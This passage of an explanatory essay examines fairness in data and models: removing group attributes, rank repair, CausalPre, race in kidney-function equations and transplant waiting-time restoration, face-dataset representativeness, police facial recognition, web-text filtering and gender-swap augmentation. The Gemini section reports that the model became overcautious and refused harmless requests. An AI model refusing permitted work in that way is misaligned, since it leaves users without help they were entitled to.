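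The employer deletes the group column and trains a model on district alone. The model gives northerners a 54 percent chance of acceptance and southerners 36 percent. If the employer takes everyone above 50 percent, it accepts 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. The gap between the groups is now 60 points, up from 30 in the assessors' decisions. Keeping the group column would have been worse, because the employer would have accepted all of A and none of B. But deletion harms the 20 people in group A who live in the south, who would have been accepted if the column had been kept.

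The employer could delete district too. In a real dataset, though, deleting any proxy also removes some useful information, and a combination of columns that each look harmless can still reveal a person's group. A developer can check for this as Ceccon and colleagues did, by training another model to guess the group from the remaining columns. In this example, that model would be right 80 percent of the time.

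Deleting group information can also cause errors where nobody was prejudiced, if the same measurement means different things in different groups. A model may then need the group as an input to use the measurement correctly.

### Aligning a feature by rank

In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), Michael Feldman and colleagues proposed changing the features until they no longer reveal the group. For a numerical feature such as a test score, the method has three steps:

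1. Rank people within their own group.
2. Match people who hold the same rank in each group.
3. Give them all the median of their scores, which for two groups is the midpoint.

| Rank within group | A's original score | B's original score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 76 | 83 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 44 | 52 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 45 |

With a pass mark of 60, four people from A and two from B pass on the original scores. On the repaired scores, three from each group pass. The ranking within each group is unchanged, and a person's score no longer helps predict which group they belong to.

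Suppose two people both scored 60. After the repair, the one in group A has 52 and the one in group B has 70. The repair is fair if the groups are equally able and the test is biased, which is the "we're all equal" assumption. If the test is accurate, the repair puts an 18-point gap between two people of the same ability. A developer who is unsure can repair the scores halfway, to 56 and 65, but this leaves some information about group membership in the data.

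The employer also has to know a new applicant's group to repair that person's score. So the records have to keep group membership even though the method removes it from the features. Auditors need this information too.

Repairing each feature separately can leave combinations of features that reveal group membership. Suppose people in group A who do well on a test tend to do badly in an interview, while people in group B tend to do well on both or badly on both. After the repair, neither score alone reveals the group, but someone with two high scores probably belongs to B.

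### Removing only some of the influence

Aligning by rank removes the whole difference between groups, whatever caused it, while causal methods try to remove only the part that somebody considers unfair. Zheng and colleagues use the example of hiring for manual labour, where past employers preferred men to women regardless of strength. It may be reasonable for strength to affect who gets a job lifting heavy boxes, even though men are stronger on average, but it isn't reasonable for sex to affect the decision in any other way.

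They aim for a standard called justifiable fairness. A protected attribute may influence the outcome only through features that somebody has declared "admissible". If we could change an applicant's sex while holding those features fixed, the prediction should stay the same. Their program, CausalPre, changes the data as follows:

1. An analyst sorts the columns into protected attributes, inadmissible features (which carry information about the protected attributes and shouldn't count), admissible features, additional features unconnected with the protected attributes, and the label.
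2. The program estimates how the features occur together, so that it can preserve this pattern. Twenty columns with ten possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations, so it works with small, overlapping sets of closely related columns.
3. It estimates how often each label occurs for each combination of admissible and additional features, ignoring all the others.
4. It changes the records until they match both estimates.

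The result should follow the distribution

P(all features) × P(label | admissible and additional features).

Here is an invented example with 100 men and 100 women, in which strength is admissible.

| | Strong men | Other men | Strong women | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Hired, original records | 54 | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| Hired, corrected records | 48 | 8 | 16 | 16 |

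Employers hired 64 of the 80 strong applicants, or 80 percent, and 24 of the 120 others, or 20 percent. The correction applies these rates to both sexes. The gap between men and women falls from 56 points to 24, and the remaining gap is due entirely to strength. The correction doesn't change anyone's recorded strength. Zheng and colleagues criticize some earlier methods for changing it, and say these methods can produce data in which all the men are strong and all the women weak.

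Earlier causal methods also usually needed a complete diagram of which features cause which. CausalPre doesn't, but the analyst still has to sort the features in the first step. If the warehouse has forklifts, the analyst might decide that strength is inadmissible. The corrected records would then give everybody the same 44 percent chance. An analyst who classified district as an "additional feature" in the earlier example would leave the 54 and 36 percent rates in place.

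So the person who sorts the columns, often a developer, decides which influences are unfair, unless a law, a regulator or a professional body has already settled the question. The data can show that sex and strength are related, but not whether strength should count.

### A multiplier for race

Professional bodies in kidney medicine made a decision of this kind in public, and researchers could check the results against a good measurement. Doctors assess kidneys by their glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid they filter from the blood each minute, usually given in millilitres per minute for a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres. A GFR that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease. In the United States, patients who aren't yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their GFR is 20 or below.

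Measuring the kidneys' filtration rate directly means injecting a substance and tracking how quickly it disappears over several hours, which is impractical for routine care. Laboratories usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a muscle waste product that the kidneys remove. A high level in the blood suggests that the kidneys are filtering poorly, but having large muscles or recently eating meat can also raise it.

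The first widely used equation, published in 1999, raised the estimate by 21 percent for black patients. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, quote its justification, that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". A new equation in 2009 lowered the multiplier from 1.21 to 1.159. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, it is

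GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)⁻¹·²⁰⁹ × 0.9929ᵃᵍᵉ × 1.159 if he is black.

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, the estimate is 18.5 if he is white and 21.4 if he is black. With the same blood test result, only the white man could start building up waiting time.

The multiplier was introduced as a correction. In the study data, black participants had more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured GFR, so an equation without race would have underestimated black patients' kidney function. Aligning creatinine by rank would have given both groups the same distribution of creatinine, which would have hidden some of the higher rate of kidney failure among black Americans. The multiplier avoided this because it came from comparing people whose kidneys worked equally well.

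But the explanation about muscle is poorly supported. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, studied 1,248 Americans with chronic kidney disease. At the same age, sex and measured GFR, black participants had 10.7 percent more creatinine. In an equation fitted to these patients, the adjustment for race was 12.8 percent. It was still 8.7 percent after the researchers allowed for several measures of body composition and the creatinine in patients' urine. Most of the difference therefore has a cause that these measures miss or capture poorly.

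The percentage of a person's African ancestry worked as well as race in the equation. This doesn't show that the cause is genetic, because ancestry and race were so closely related in the sample that either could stand in for social conditions.

### Dropping the multiplier and refitting the equation

By 2021 some American hospitals had stopped using the multiplier, so they calculated black patients' estimates in the same way as everyone else's. The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology had set up a task force in July 2020 to find a common approach. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, it spent ten months comparing the options on six criteria, including accuracy, the consequences for care and how patient-centred each option was.

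The task force recommended an equation that researchers had refitted without race. They took the data behind the 2009 equation, left out the race column and estimated all the other numbers again. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine, the 2021 equation is

GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)⁻¹·²⁰⁰ × 0.9938ᵃᵍᵉ.

The 50-year-old man's estimate is now 19.7, whatever his race. That is between his two earlier results.

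*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared the equations with measured GFR in 4,050 other people, 579 of them black. The middle columns give the median error.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap | Estimates more than 30% wrong (black, other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 | 14.9%, 10.5% |
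| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 | 13.6%, 10.5% |
| 2021, refitted | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 | 12.8%, 13.5% |

The old equation overestimated kidney function more for black participants than for others. Dropping the multiplier reversed this gap and more than doubled it. Refitting the equation left the gap at that larger size but split it between the groups, so that estimates were too low for black participants and too high for everyone else.

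How the error is divided depends on who was in the original data. Inker and colleagues varied the black share of that data from 0 to 100 percent by giving participants different weights. This moved error from one group to the other but didn't change the gap. (Reweighting moved errors between groups in a similar way.)

The 2021 equation looks better when judged by large errors. Its estimates were wrong by more than 30 percent about equally often for black participants and for everyone else, whereas the 2009 equation made such errors more often for black participants. The gap narrowed partly because the 2021 equation did worse than the 2009 equation for everyone else.

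Small average errors matter when many people are near a threshold. Inker and colleagues calculated that the 2021 equation would raise the number of black American adults classified as having chronic kidney disease from 4.56 million to 5.18 million. Among other adults, the number would fall from 25.2 million to 22 million.

### Patients in London and Amsterdam

The 2021 equation came from data that divided people into black and non-black, with too few participants from other minorities to check it separately for them. *Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease* (Paterson, Vito and colleagues, 2026) reports that among the HEROIC study's 188 London patients, all with diabetes and kidney disease, the equation underestimated GFR by 7.6 in black patients and overestimated it by 7.5 in South Asian patients. In that study, an estimate of 45 would mean a true rate of about 53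 on average for a black patient and 37 for a South Asian patient.

Only about 17 of the patients were black, so the figure for them is very uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval is 2.3 to 13.1, which includes the 3.6 in the American study. The South Asian result is more certain because it comes from about 87 patients. Paterson and colleagues worry more about that result, because overestimating kidney function can delay treatment.

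Removing race probably didn't create the South Asian error. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* cites preliminary data in which the 2009 equation already overestimated GFR in Indian patients. But the 2021 equation generally gives higher estimates for people who aren't black, so it has probably made the error worse.

In a larger English study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026) measured GFR in 1,167 adults with moderate chronic kidney disease, but only 60 were black and 66 South Asian. The 2021 creatinine equation seemed less accurate for black than for white participants. Removing the multiplier from the older equation made no significant difference to its accuracy for black participants, but with only 60 people the study could easily have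 missed a real difference. Lamb and colleagues say their data can't show which equation is most accurate for these groups in England.

*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation* (Huisman, Vosters and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2009 and 2021 equations in 21,617 people in Amsterdam. The equations agreed on whether someone had chronic kidney disease in about 99 percent of them, and the researchers conclude that doctors can use either. The high agreement gives limited support for that conclusion, because the participants were 44 on average and mostly healthy, and most of the diagnoses came from protein in the urine, which neither equation affects. Among people of African Surinamese and Ghanaian origin, the number with an estimated GFR below 60 rose from 88 with the 2009 equation to 164 with the 2021 equation. The study didn't measure GFR directly, so it can't show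 which number was closer to the truth.

### Giving back waiting time

On July 27, 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which makes the rules for American transplants, banned formulas that include race. To repair the harm the old equations had done, it began requiring transplant programmes on January 5, 2023 to restore waiting time that black patients had lost. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, by Lyden, Miller and colleagues at the national transplant registry, gives these dates, but a Boston Medical Center news account, *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*, dates the second policy to December 2023.

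To recover waiting time for a patient, a programme had to document that the patient's estimate was above 20 with race in the equation but would have been 20 or below without it. The patient's waiting time then ran from the date of that estimate. The black man in the earlier example would qualify, since his estimate is 21.4 with race and 19.7 without it. Programmes need to know each patient's race to correct for its earlier use in the equation. They had until January 3, 2024, to submit changes for patients already on their lists, and they must still check new patients.

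By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time, according to HealthDay (2026), which summarises a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. The median gain was 1.7 years. The total was 51,061 years, or a mean of about 2.4 years per candidate. The mean is higher than the median because some candidates gained far more than others.

Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 candidates, 31 percent of them black, using an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a policy with the level and trend after it. The policy was associated with a rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among black candidates, while the change among everyone else was 0.6, which could be due to chance. The rate then fell by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings each month in both groups.

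Other events in early 2023 could have contributed to the rise, since nobody assigned the policy at random, but they would have had to affect black candidates much more than others. Lyden and colleagues, who used a different method and data up to March 2024, also found that transplants from deceased donors increased for black candidates but not for comparable candidates of other races. They found no difference in deaths on the waiting list.

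In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund says the later flattening occurred because the policy has now settled "a historical debt of inequity." That may be part of it, but the rate fell just as fast for everyone else, so a cause that affected all candidates seems more likely.

Garimella also found no drop in transplants for other patients, perhaps because more kidneys became available. Waiting time only decides who gets a kidney first, so if the supply had stayed the same, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for black candidates would have reduced transplants for the others by about 2.4 per 1,000.

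Many patients recovered no waiting time. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports Jesse Schold's finding that 32 percent of black candidates' listings were modified over about a year, and that the share varied between transplant centres. Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of 274 black candidates at one Chicago centre gained waiting time, by an average of 2.7 years, but 104 lacked the old laboratory results they needed. Schold suggests that patients with better access to health care probably also had better access to old results. If so, the remedy did least for people whom the health system had already served badly. It also did nothing for patients who never reached the waiting list.

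### Whether removing race corrected the error

Hsu and colleagues opposed removing race from equations that use creatinine alone. In their data, an equation without race underestimated black participants' GFR by 4.0, compared with 1.1 for an equation with race. Its estimates were within 10 percent of the measured value for 31 percent of black participants, compared with 42 percent for the equation with race. Inker and colleagues found a similar pattern but thought that the 2021 equation was accurate enough for many clinical purposes and might be more equitable than simply dropping the multiplier.

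On this evidence, removing race redistributed the error more than it corrected it. Whether that was a good decision also depends on the consequences of each error, because overestimates and underestimates cause different kinds of harm. An estimate that is too low can get a patient to a specialist or onto the transplant list earlier. It can also lead a doctor to stop metformin, a common diabetes drug, or to avoid a scan that needs contrast dye. One estimate has to serve people who would need different standards, as with Jeffrey's batch of vaccine. Someone concerned mainly with transplants has good reason to prefer the 2021 equation, while someone choosing drugs might not.

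The evidence is also thinnest at the low GFRs that matter most for transplants. Only 14 of the black participants in Inker and colleagues' comparison had a measured GFR below 30, so their average errors are a poor guide to accuracy for patients near 20. Some of the patients who recovered waiting time may have had a true rate above 20 on the date to which it was backdated. But the argument for the remedy doesn't depend entirely on accuracy. Patients with the same blood test result, age and sex had faced different rules because of their race, and doctors' main reason for this was a claim about muscle that explained little of the difference.

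The old equation also classified every patient as either black or not. A patient with one black parent could get either of two estimates, 16 percent apart, depending on how their race was recorded.

### A measurement that needs no race adjustment

Cystatin C, a small protein that the kidneys also filter from the blood, makes the choice easier. Its level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. Hsu and colleagues found that black and non-black participants with the same age, sex and measured GFR had almost identical levels. An equation using cystatin C without race underestimated GFR by only 0.3 in both groups, and adding race brought no meaningful improvement. In Inker and colleagues' comparison, the gap between the two groups was 0.8, which could be due to chance.

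Some inequality remains that the average does not show. The cystatin C equation's estimates were off by more than 30 percent for 15.4 percent of black participants and 11.1 percent of others. Using both markers in a refitted equation reduced these figures to 9.5 and 9.2 percent, but brought back an average gap of 3.0, less than half the gap with creatinine alone.

Cystatin C also has drawbacks. Smoking and steroid drugs can affect its levels, and in England a test costs about £3.80, compared with £0.43 for creatinine. Results may also differ between laboratories. In Lamb and colleagues' study, one manufacturer's test gave readings about 12 percent too high. Only 72.5 percent of the estimates from cystatin C were within 30 percent of measured GFR, compared with 89.5 percent after the researchers recalibrated the readings against another manufacturer's test. Most hospital laboratories can't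 make that adjustment.

American guidelines recommend cystatin C for confirming an estimate from creatinine, but England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence does not yet recommend equations that use it. It is unclear whether cystatin C would also remove the error for South Asian patients. Lamb and colleagues found no sign that its accuracy differed between ethnic groups, but they had few South Asian participants. The HEROIC researchers did not test equations that use cystatin C.

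## Representative data: whose faces and whose words to include

Lamb and colleagues' study included black and South Asian patients in roughly the same proportions as the English population. Although the sample was representative in that sense, it had too few patients from either group to show which kidney function equation worked best for them.

Data are representative only in relation to a population that somebody has chosen. Portraits of every British MP, for example, would represent Parliament but not the British public. People who agree on the population may still disagree about how many cases to include from each group. Proportional sampling gives each group the same share of the data as it has of the population, while equal representation gives every group the same number of cases. Someone testing a model may instead want enough cases from each group to estimate the model's error rate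 for that group to a stated accuracy.

Suppose groups A, B and C make up 90, 8 and 2 percent of a town, and a face-recognition program gets 10 percent of pictures wrong in every group. With *n* pictures of a group and an error rate *e*, the usual 95 percent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*e*(1 − *e*) / *n*).

| Aim | Pictures of A, B and C | Margin of error for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, 1,000 pictures | 900, 80 and 20 | 2, 7 and 13 points |
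| Equal, 1,000 pictures | about 333 each | 3.2 points each |
| Accurate to 3 points | 385 each | 3 points each |

The proportional sample gives the best picture of the town as a whole but is almost useless for group C. A tester sampling the town at random would need about 19,000 pictures in total to get 385 of C. Equal numbers don't guarantee equally precise estimates. If the program got 35 percent of C's pictures wrong, the tester would need about 970 pictures of C for the same margin of error. A tester can still calculate the error rate for the whole town from an equal sample by weighting the three groups' results at 90, 8 and 2 percent.

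No such formula gives the number of pictures of a group needed to train a model. The number depends on how hard those pictures are to classify and how much the model can learn from pictures of everyone else.

### Testing programs on more kinds of faces

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Developers could easily have missed this, because the standard test collections contained few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government collection meant to be geographically diverse, darker-skinned women made up 4.4 percent of the 500 people. A program that misclassified 34.7 percent of those women and 0.8 percent of everyone else would still have had an overall accuracy of 97.7 percent. With only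 22 such women in the collection, the margin of error on their error rate would have been about 20 percentage points.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, in countries where most people have dark skin or most have light skin. This gave them about 270 darker-skinned women, and a margin of error of about 6 points for that group. The collection doesn't represent the world, since it has no Asian or American parliament. Skin colour also largely coincides with continent, so differences in how countries photograph their politicians could have affected the results. But error rates were also highest for darker-skinned women among the South African members alone, about a fifth of whom had lighter skin.

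A newer test collection, FHIBE, has much more detail. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sony AI gathered 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The people consented, were paid and described their own ancestry and pronouns, and they can withdraw their pictures at any time. Almost 45 percent of the images come from Africa and only 4.4 percent from Europe, which doesn't match the world's population but gives testers many pictures of people whom other collections leave out. In COCO, a widely used collection, an estimated 3 percent of images come from Africa.

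Even this collection is small once testers combine characteristics. Its people fall into 1,234 groups by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, and the median group has nine images. At an error rate of 10 percent, nine images give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Measuring every group to within 3 points would take about 475,000 images. Sony spent about $30 on collection for each image it published, so collecting that many would cost about $14 million, before legal work and checking.

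In tests by Xiang and colleagues, the programs did badly most often on older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But one face detector did best on a group of women with Asian ancestry, and another on a group of women with African ancestry.

The detailed labels helped the researchers look for causes. Three programs that check whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for women, and the researchers traced this to women's more varied hairstyles. A developer could therefore train a program to handle changes in hairstyle instead of just collecting more women's faces. The labels also suggested why two collections gave opposite results. Programs that find people in pictures did better on darker-skinned people in FHIBE, but on lighter-skinned people in an older collection called FACET. One such program showed no significant difference by skin tone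 in FHIBE pictures where most of the body was visible. Differences in pose and in how much of the body is hidden may explain much of the disagreement.

More representative pictures can't help a model answer a question that a person's face doesn't answer, such as what they do for a living. When Xiang and colleagues asked a model called BLIP-2 for people's occupations, it sometimes answered "prostitute" or "drug dealer", and did so more often for some groups than for others. *FairLens* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about pictures, includes questions of this kind and counts "Cannot tell" as the right answer. But it covers only people aged 25 to 65, so it can't show how models treat people over 65.

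### Police searches

The gaps that Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2018 have narrowed in some products but haven't disappeared. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between groups remain in the US government's latest tests of face matching.

British police search a database of some 19 million custody photographs about 25,000 times a month. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the country's centre for measurement science, tested the search program. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the setting police use, the program finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches if that person is in the database, but that "in a limited set of circumstances" it is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups. Eastern Eye reports that, at a lower setting, the laboratory found a false positive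 rate of 0.04 percent for white people, 4 percent for Asian people, 5.5 percent for black people and 9.9 percent for black women.

The setting determines how similar two faces must be before the program reports a match, so choosing a better setting may be part of the remedy. A companion Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that a replacement program can search accurately at settings where its results do not differ significantly between groups. The National Physical Laboratory also found no significant differences at two of three settings in a program that scans live video. These results are more reassuring if the tests included many people from each group.

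Newer versions of a program can also make fewer errors. Biometric Update reports that between 2018 and 2024 the maker of the police program reduced its false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, its worst-served group, from 1.9 to 0.5 percent. None of these sources describes the makers' training images, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from more representative data.

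In November 2026 police inspectors reported that facial recognition searches were still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a second-hand account based on the *Guardian*. The inspectors also found that some investigators didn't know they had to look for other evidence before acting on a match.

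### Google's pictures of the past

Training and test pictures show real people, whereas generating a picture requires choosing whom to show, and sometimes the facts limit that choice. In February 2024 Google enabled its chatbot, Gemini, to generate pictures of people, and withdrew the feature about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) describes complaints about pictures of black Nazi soldiers and black Vikings and about an apparent refusal to draw white people. Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

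Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users all over the world might ask for football players or someone walking a dog, but had not allowed for requests where a range would be wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests. Raghavan didn't mention the training data or explain how the tuning worked, so the episode is poor evidence about what happens when developers balance the pictures a model learns from.

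The case still clearly shows that balance and accuracy can conflict. Google can reasonably show a variety of people when someone asks for a dog walker, because the request doesn't specify a population. A request for a Viking does, and most Vikings looked alike in some respects. As with the photographs of chief executives, Google had to know whether a picture should show the facts or an ideal, but here the answer depended on the request.

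Raghavan said that Gemini should show a range of people for general requests and be accurate about particular historical settings, which is sensible but doesn't settle every case. Britain had a few women doctors by the end of Queen Victoria's reign, so one picture of a Victorian woman doctor is accurate. Ten pictures of Victorian doctors, five of them women, would give a false impression of the profession, even though each picture could be accurate. Accuracy in this case depends on the whole set of pictures, which a user who asks for only one doesn't see.

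### Uneven archives

Historians have a further reason to be careful about balance, because the imbalance in an old collection is part of what they study. *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval* (Gavali, Sebastian and colleagues, 2026) examines an archive of more than 50,000 photographs that the German Colonial Society and its successors collected between 1887 and 1943. The catalogue names somebody in 22 percent of the records it classes as showing Europeans, but in only 3.5 percent of those it classes as showing Africans. Most of the Africans it names are titled rulers, and others appear only under descriptions such as "2 plantation workers".

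A balanced sample of 1,000 named Europeans and 1,000 named Africans might be useful for training a program to recognise names. But a historian who saw only that sample couldn't tell that the cataloguers had named Europeans about six times as often as Africans, and might think that most of the Africans in the photographs were rulers.

In *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025), Havens, Bach and colleagues argue that removing bias from a catalogue makes it impossible to study that bias as part of history. They therefore trained models to flag biased descriptions instead of deleting them. Some of these descriptions contain no offensive words. For example, one Scottish catalogue entry says that a doctor with two small children tried to return to full-time medicine "but this just wasn't to be", without mentioning whether her husband had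 the same difficulty.

Gavali and colleagues describe a compromise in which archivists keep the original description and add explanations and modern terms beside it. People can then find the photograph by searching for either the old or the modern terms. This protects the evidence, though they will still come across the old insults.

Correcting the search program instead of the archive can also fail. Gavali and colleagues cite a test that used colonial photographs to evaluate DebiasCLIP, a version of a picture-and-word matching model that was trained to rely less on characteristics such as sex and race. It was worse than the unmodified model at finding pictures of women, and when the testers searched for a white person, it returned no white people. The correction was based on modern photographs, which is probably why it failed on old ones.

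### Choosing web pages

Developers of language models start with more web pages than anyone could read, so they use programs to decide which to keep. The simplest method is to delete every page that contains a word from a blocklist, which is usually a list of obscene words. This method ignores what the rest of the page says, so it can delete medical advice along with pornography.

To build a quality classifier, developers collect text they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles and books, and train a model to distinguish it from random web pages. The model then scores the remaining pages, and developers mostly keep those with high scores. The scores measure how closely each page resembles the chosen text, so they are a proxy for quality.

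Both methods can remove some people's writing more than others'. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages that Google researchers had cleaned with a blocklist. The blocklist removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6 percent in white American English. Dodge and colleagues identified dialects with a statistical model built from tweets, so these percentages are rough, but the differences are very large. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also among the most likely to be removed, and a sizeable minority of those the team read were neither offensive nor sexual.

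In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the kind of classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-3 and tested it on American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to those from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. It did not reliably score accurate news sources above inaccurate ones, which suggests that its scores depended more on style and subject than on accuracy. Both studies concern filters from around 2020, and newer filters may behave differently.

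Deleting offensive text has another drawback, because a model that has rarely seen insults may not recognise them. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on models with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Filtering made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it.

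In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, along with ordinary web pages. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic text at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress. After the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to steer them away from toxicity, the models trained with some 4chan text produced less toxic text than those trained without it, for a similar loss of ability. A mix with about 10 percent 4chan text worked best.

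This is a good reason not to assume that cleaner text always makes a better model. It is weaker evidence about prejudice, because the models were small and abuse on 4chan is easy to recognise, unlike the remark about the Scottish doctor. The benefit also depends on the later correction, since a model released without it would be worse.

### Swapping "he" and "she"

Besides filtering text, developers can change what it says about different groups through counterfactual augmentation. A program swaps words that refer to one group for words that refer to another, so "He is a software developer" becomes "She is a software developer". The program usually keeps the original sentence and adds the changed one. In another version of the method, the changed sentence replaces the original, and the program swaps words in only one direction, for example from "he" to "she" but not from "she" to "he".

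Suppose a collection has 300 sentences about engineers and 100 about nurses. The table shows how many use "he" and how many use "she" after each kind of change.

| | Original | Swapped copies added | Half of "he" replaced | A fifth of "he" replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 240 and 60 | 300 and 300 | 120 and 180 | 192 and 108 |
| Nurses | 10 and 90 | 100 and 100 | 5 and 95 | 8 and 92 |
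| Total | 250 and 150 | 400 and 400 | 125 and 275 | 200 and 200 |

Adding copies breaks the link between sex and occupation but doubles the amount of text. Replacing a fifth of the "he" sentences makes the totals for "he" and "she" equal, but most of the engineers are still men and even more of the nurses are women. A developer who checked only the totals would miss this remaining link between sex and occupation.

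Swaps also introduce mistakes. "Her" can become "his" or "him", so the program must work out the grammar. A pregnant woman can't simply become a pregnant man. When Görge and colleagues tested swaps on real text, their simpler program changed "the kids" in a sportsman's fond memory of the fans to "the over-70s", and changed the Catholic school in a news report about a teacher's dismissal to a "muni" school. A more careful program made it a Hindu school, which is grammatical but still false.

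### The Fraunhofer experiment

Görge and colleagues, most of them at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, combined several of these methods in December 2025. They then tested whether the corrected text produced less biased models. Their text was a collection of 50 million tokens (words and parts of words) from news, Wikipedia and other web pages. The process has four parts:

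1. A language model suggests words that refer to each group, and a person checks the list. The checker removed "manager", for instance, because it doesn't refer only to men.
2. A program counts those words and calculates how far the groups are from equal shares.
3. One language model flags sentences that may contain a stereotype. Another examines their wording, and the program deletes those with the highest scores.
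4. A program swaps words for the larger group with words for the smaller ones. It does this either simply, with a 50 percent chance of changing each suitable sentence, or with checks on grammar and fact. The new sentences replace the old ones.

The score in the second step, for *M* groups, is

½ × the sum of |group's share of the words − 1/*M*|.

The text had 592,243 words for men and 235,461 for women, so 28.4 percent of these words were female. This gave a score of 0.216, where zero would mean equal shares.

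Equal shares aren't always a sensible aim. For religion, the program's target was a fifth of the words each for Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism, Islam and Judaism. Words for Judaism made up about 15 percent, which was too low by that target but far too high by a proportional standard, since Jews are well under 1 percent of the followers of these five religions worldwide. Görge and colleagues say a developer could use population shares instead.

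The filter had some of the same faults as a blocklist. For example, it wrongly treated "he's a muslim somali immigrant" as a strong stereotype. On a sample of 134 real sentences, its labels matched those of human judges about 80 percent of the time. Labeling every sentence harmless would have matched them 77 percent of the time, but would have found no stereotypes.

A person also judged 100 of each program's swap decisions, and counted leaving a sentence unchanged as correct when a swap would have been wrong.

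| Attribute | Simple swaps: fall in score | Simple swaps: correct | Checked swaps: fall in score | Checked swaps: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 44% | 40% | 63% | 77% |
| Age | 85% | 23% | 6% | 78% |
| Religion | 47% | 6% | 7% | 46% |

For age, a developer could have balanced text or mostly correct text, but not both. For religion, neither kind of swap produced text that was balanced or mostly correct. Writers use "he" and "she" all the time, but they usually mention someone's age or religion only when it matters to the story.

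### Cleaner text, mixed results

Görge and colleagues fine-tuned (trained a little further) three existing models, with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters, on the text corrected for sex. Many earlier studies had compared a model fine-tuned on corrected text only with the original model, so it was unclear whether the correction or the extra training had made the difference. The researchers also fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of uncorrected text.

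The table gives results for the largest model. The ideal score is 0 for RedditBias and BBQ, and 50 percent for CrowS-Pairs. RedditBias compares the probabilities a model assigns to the same sentence about different groups. CrowS-Pairs measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. BBQ uses questions that don't contain enough information to answer. For the last two columns, the model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a ...". The figures in those columns, calculated from the published scores, are the female share of the gendered words it used.

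| Version of the model | RedditBias | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ | Typically female jobs | Typically male jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −4.75 | 64.1% | 0.112 | 71% | 21% |
| Fine-tuned on uncorrected text | −1.16 | 60.3% | 0.016 | 60% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned on simple swaps | −1.41 | 63.1% | 0.056 | 85% | 64% |
| Fine-tuned on checked swaps | −1.55 | 62.5% | 0.077 | 74% | 47% |

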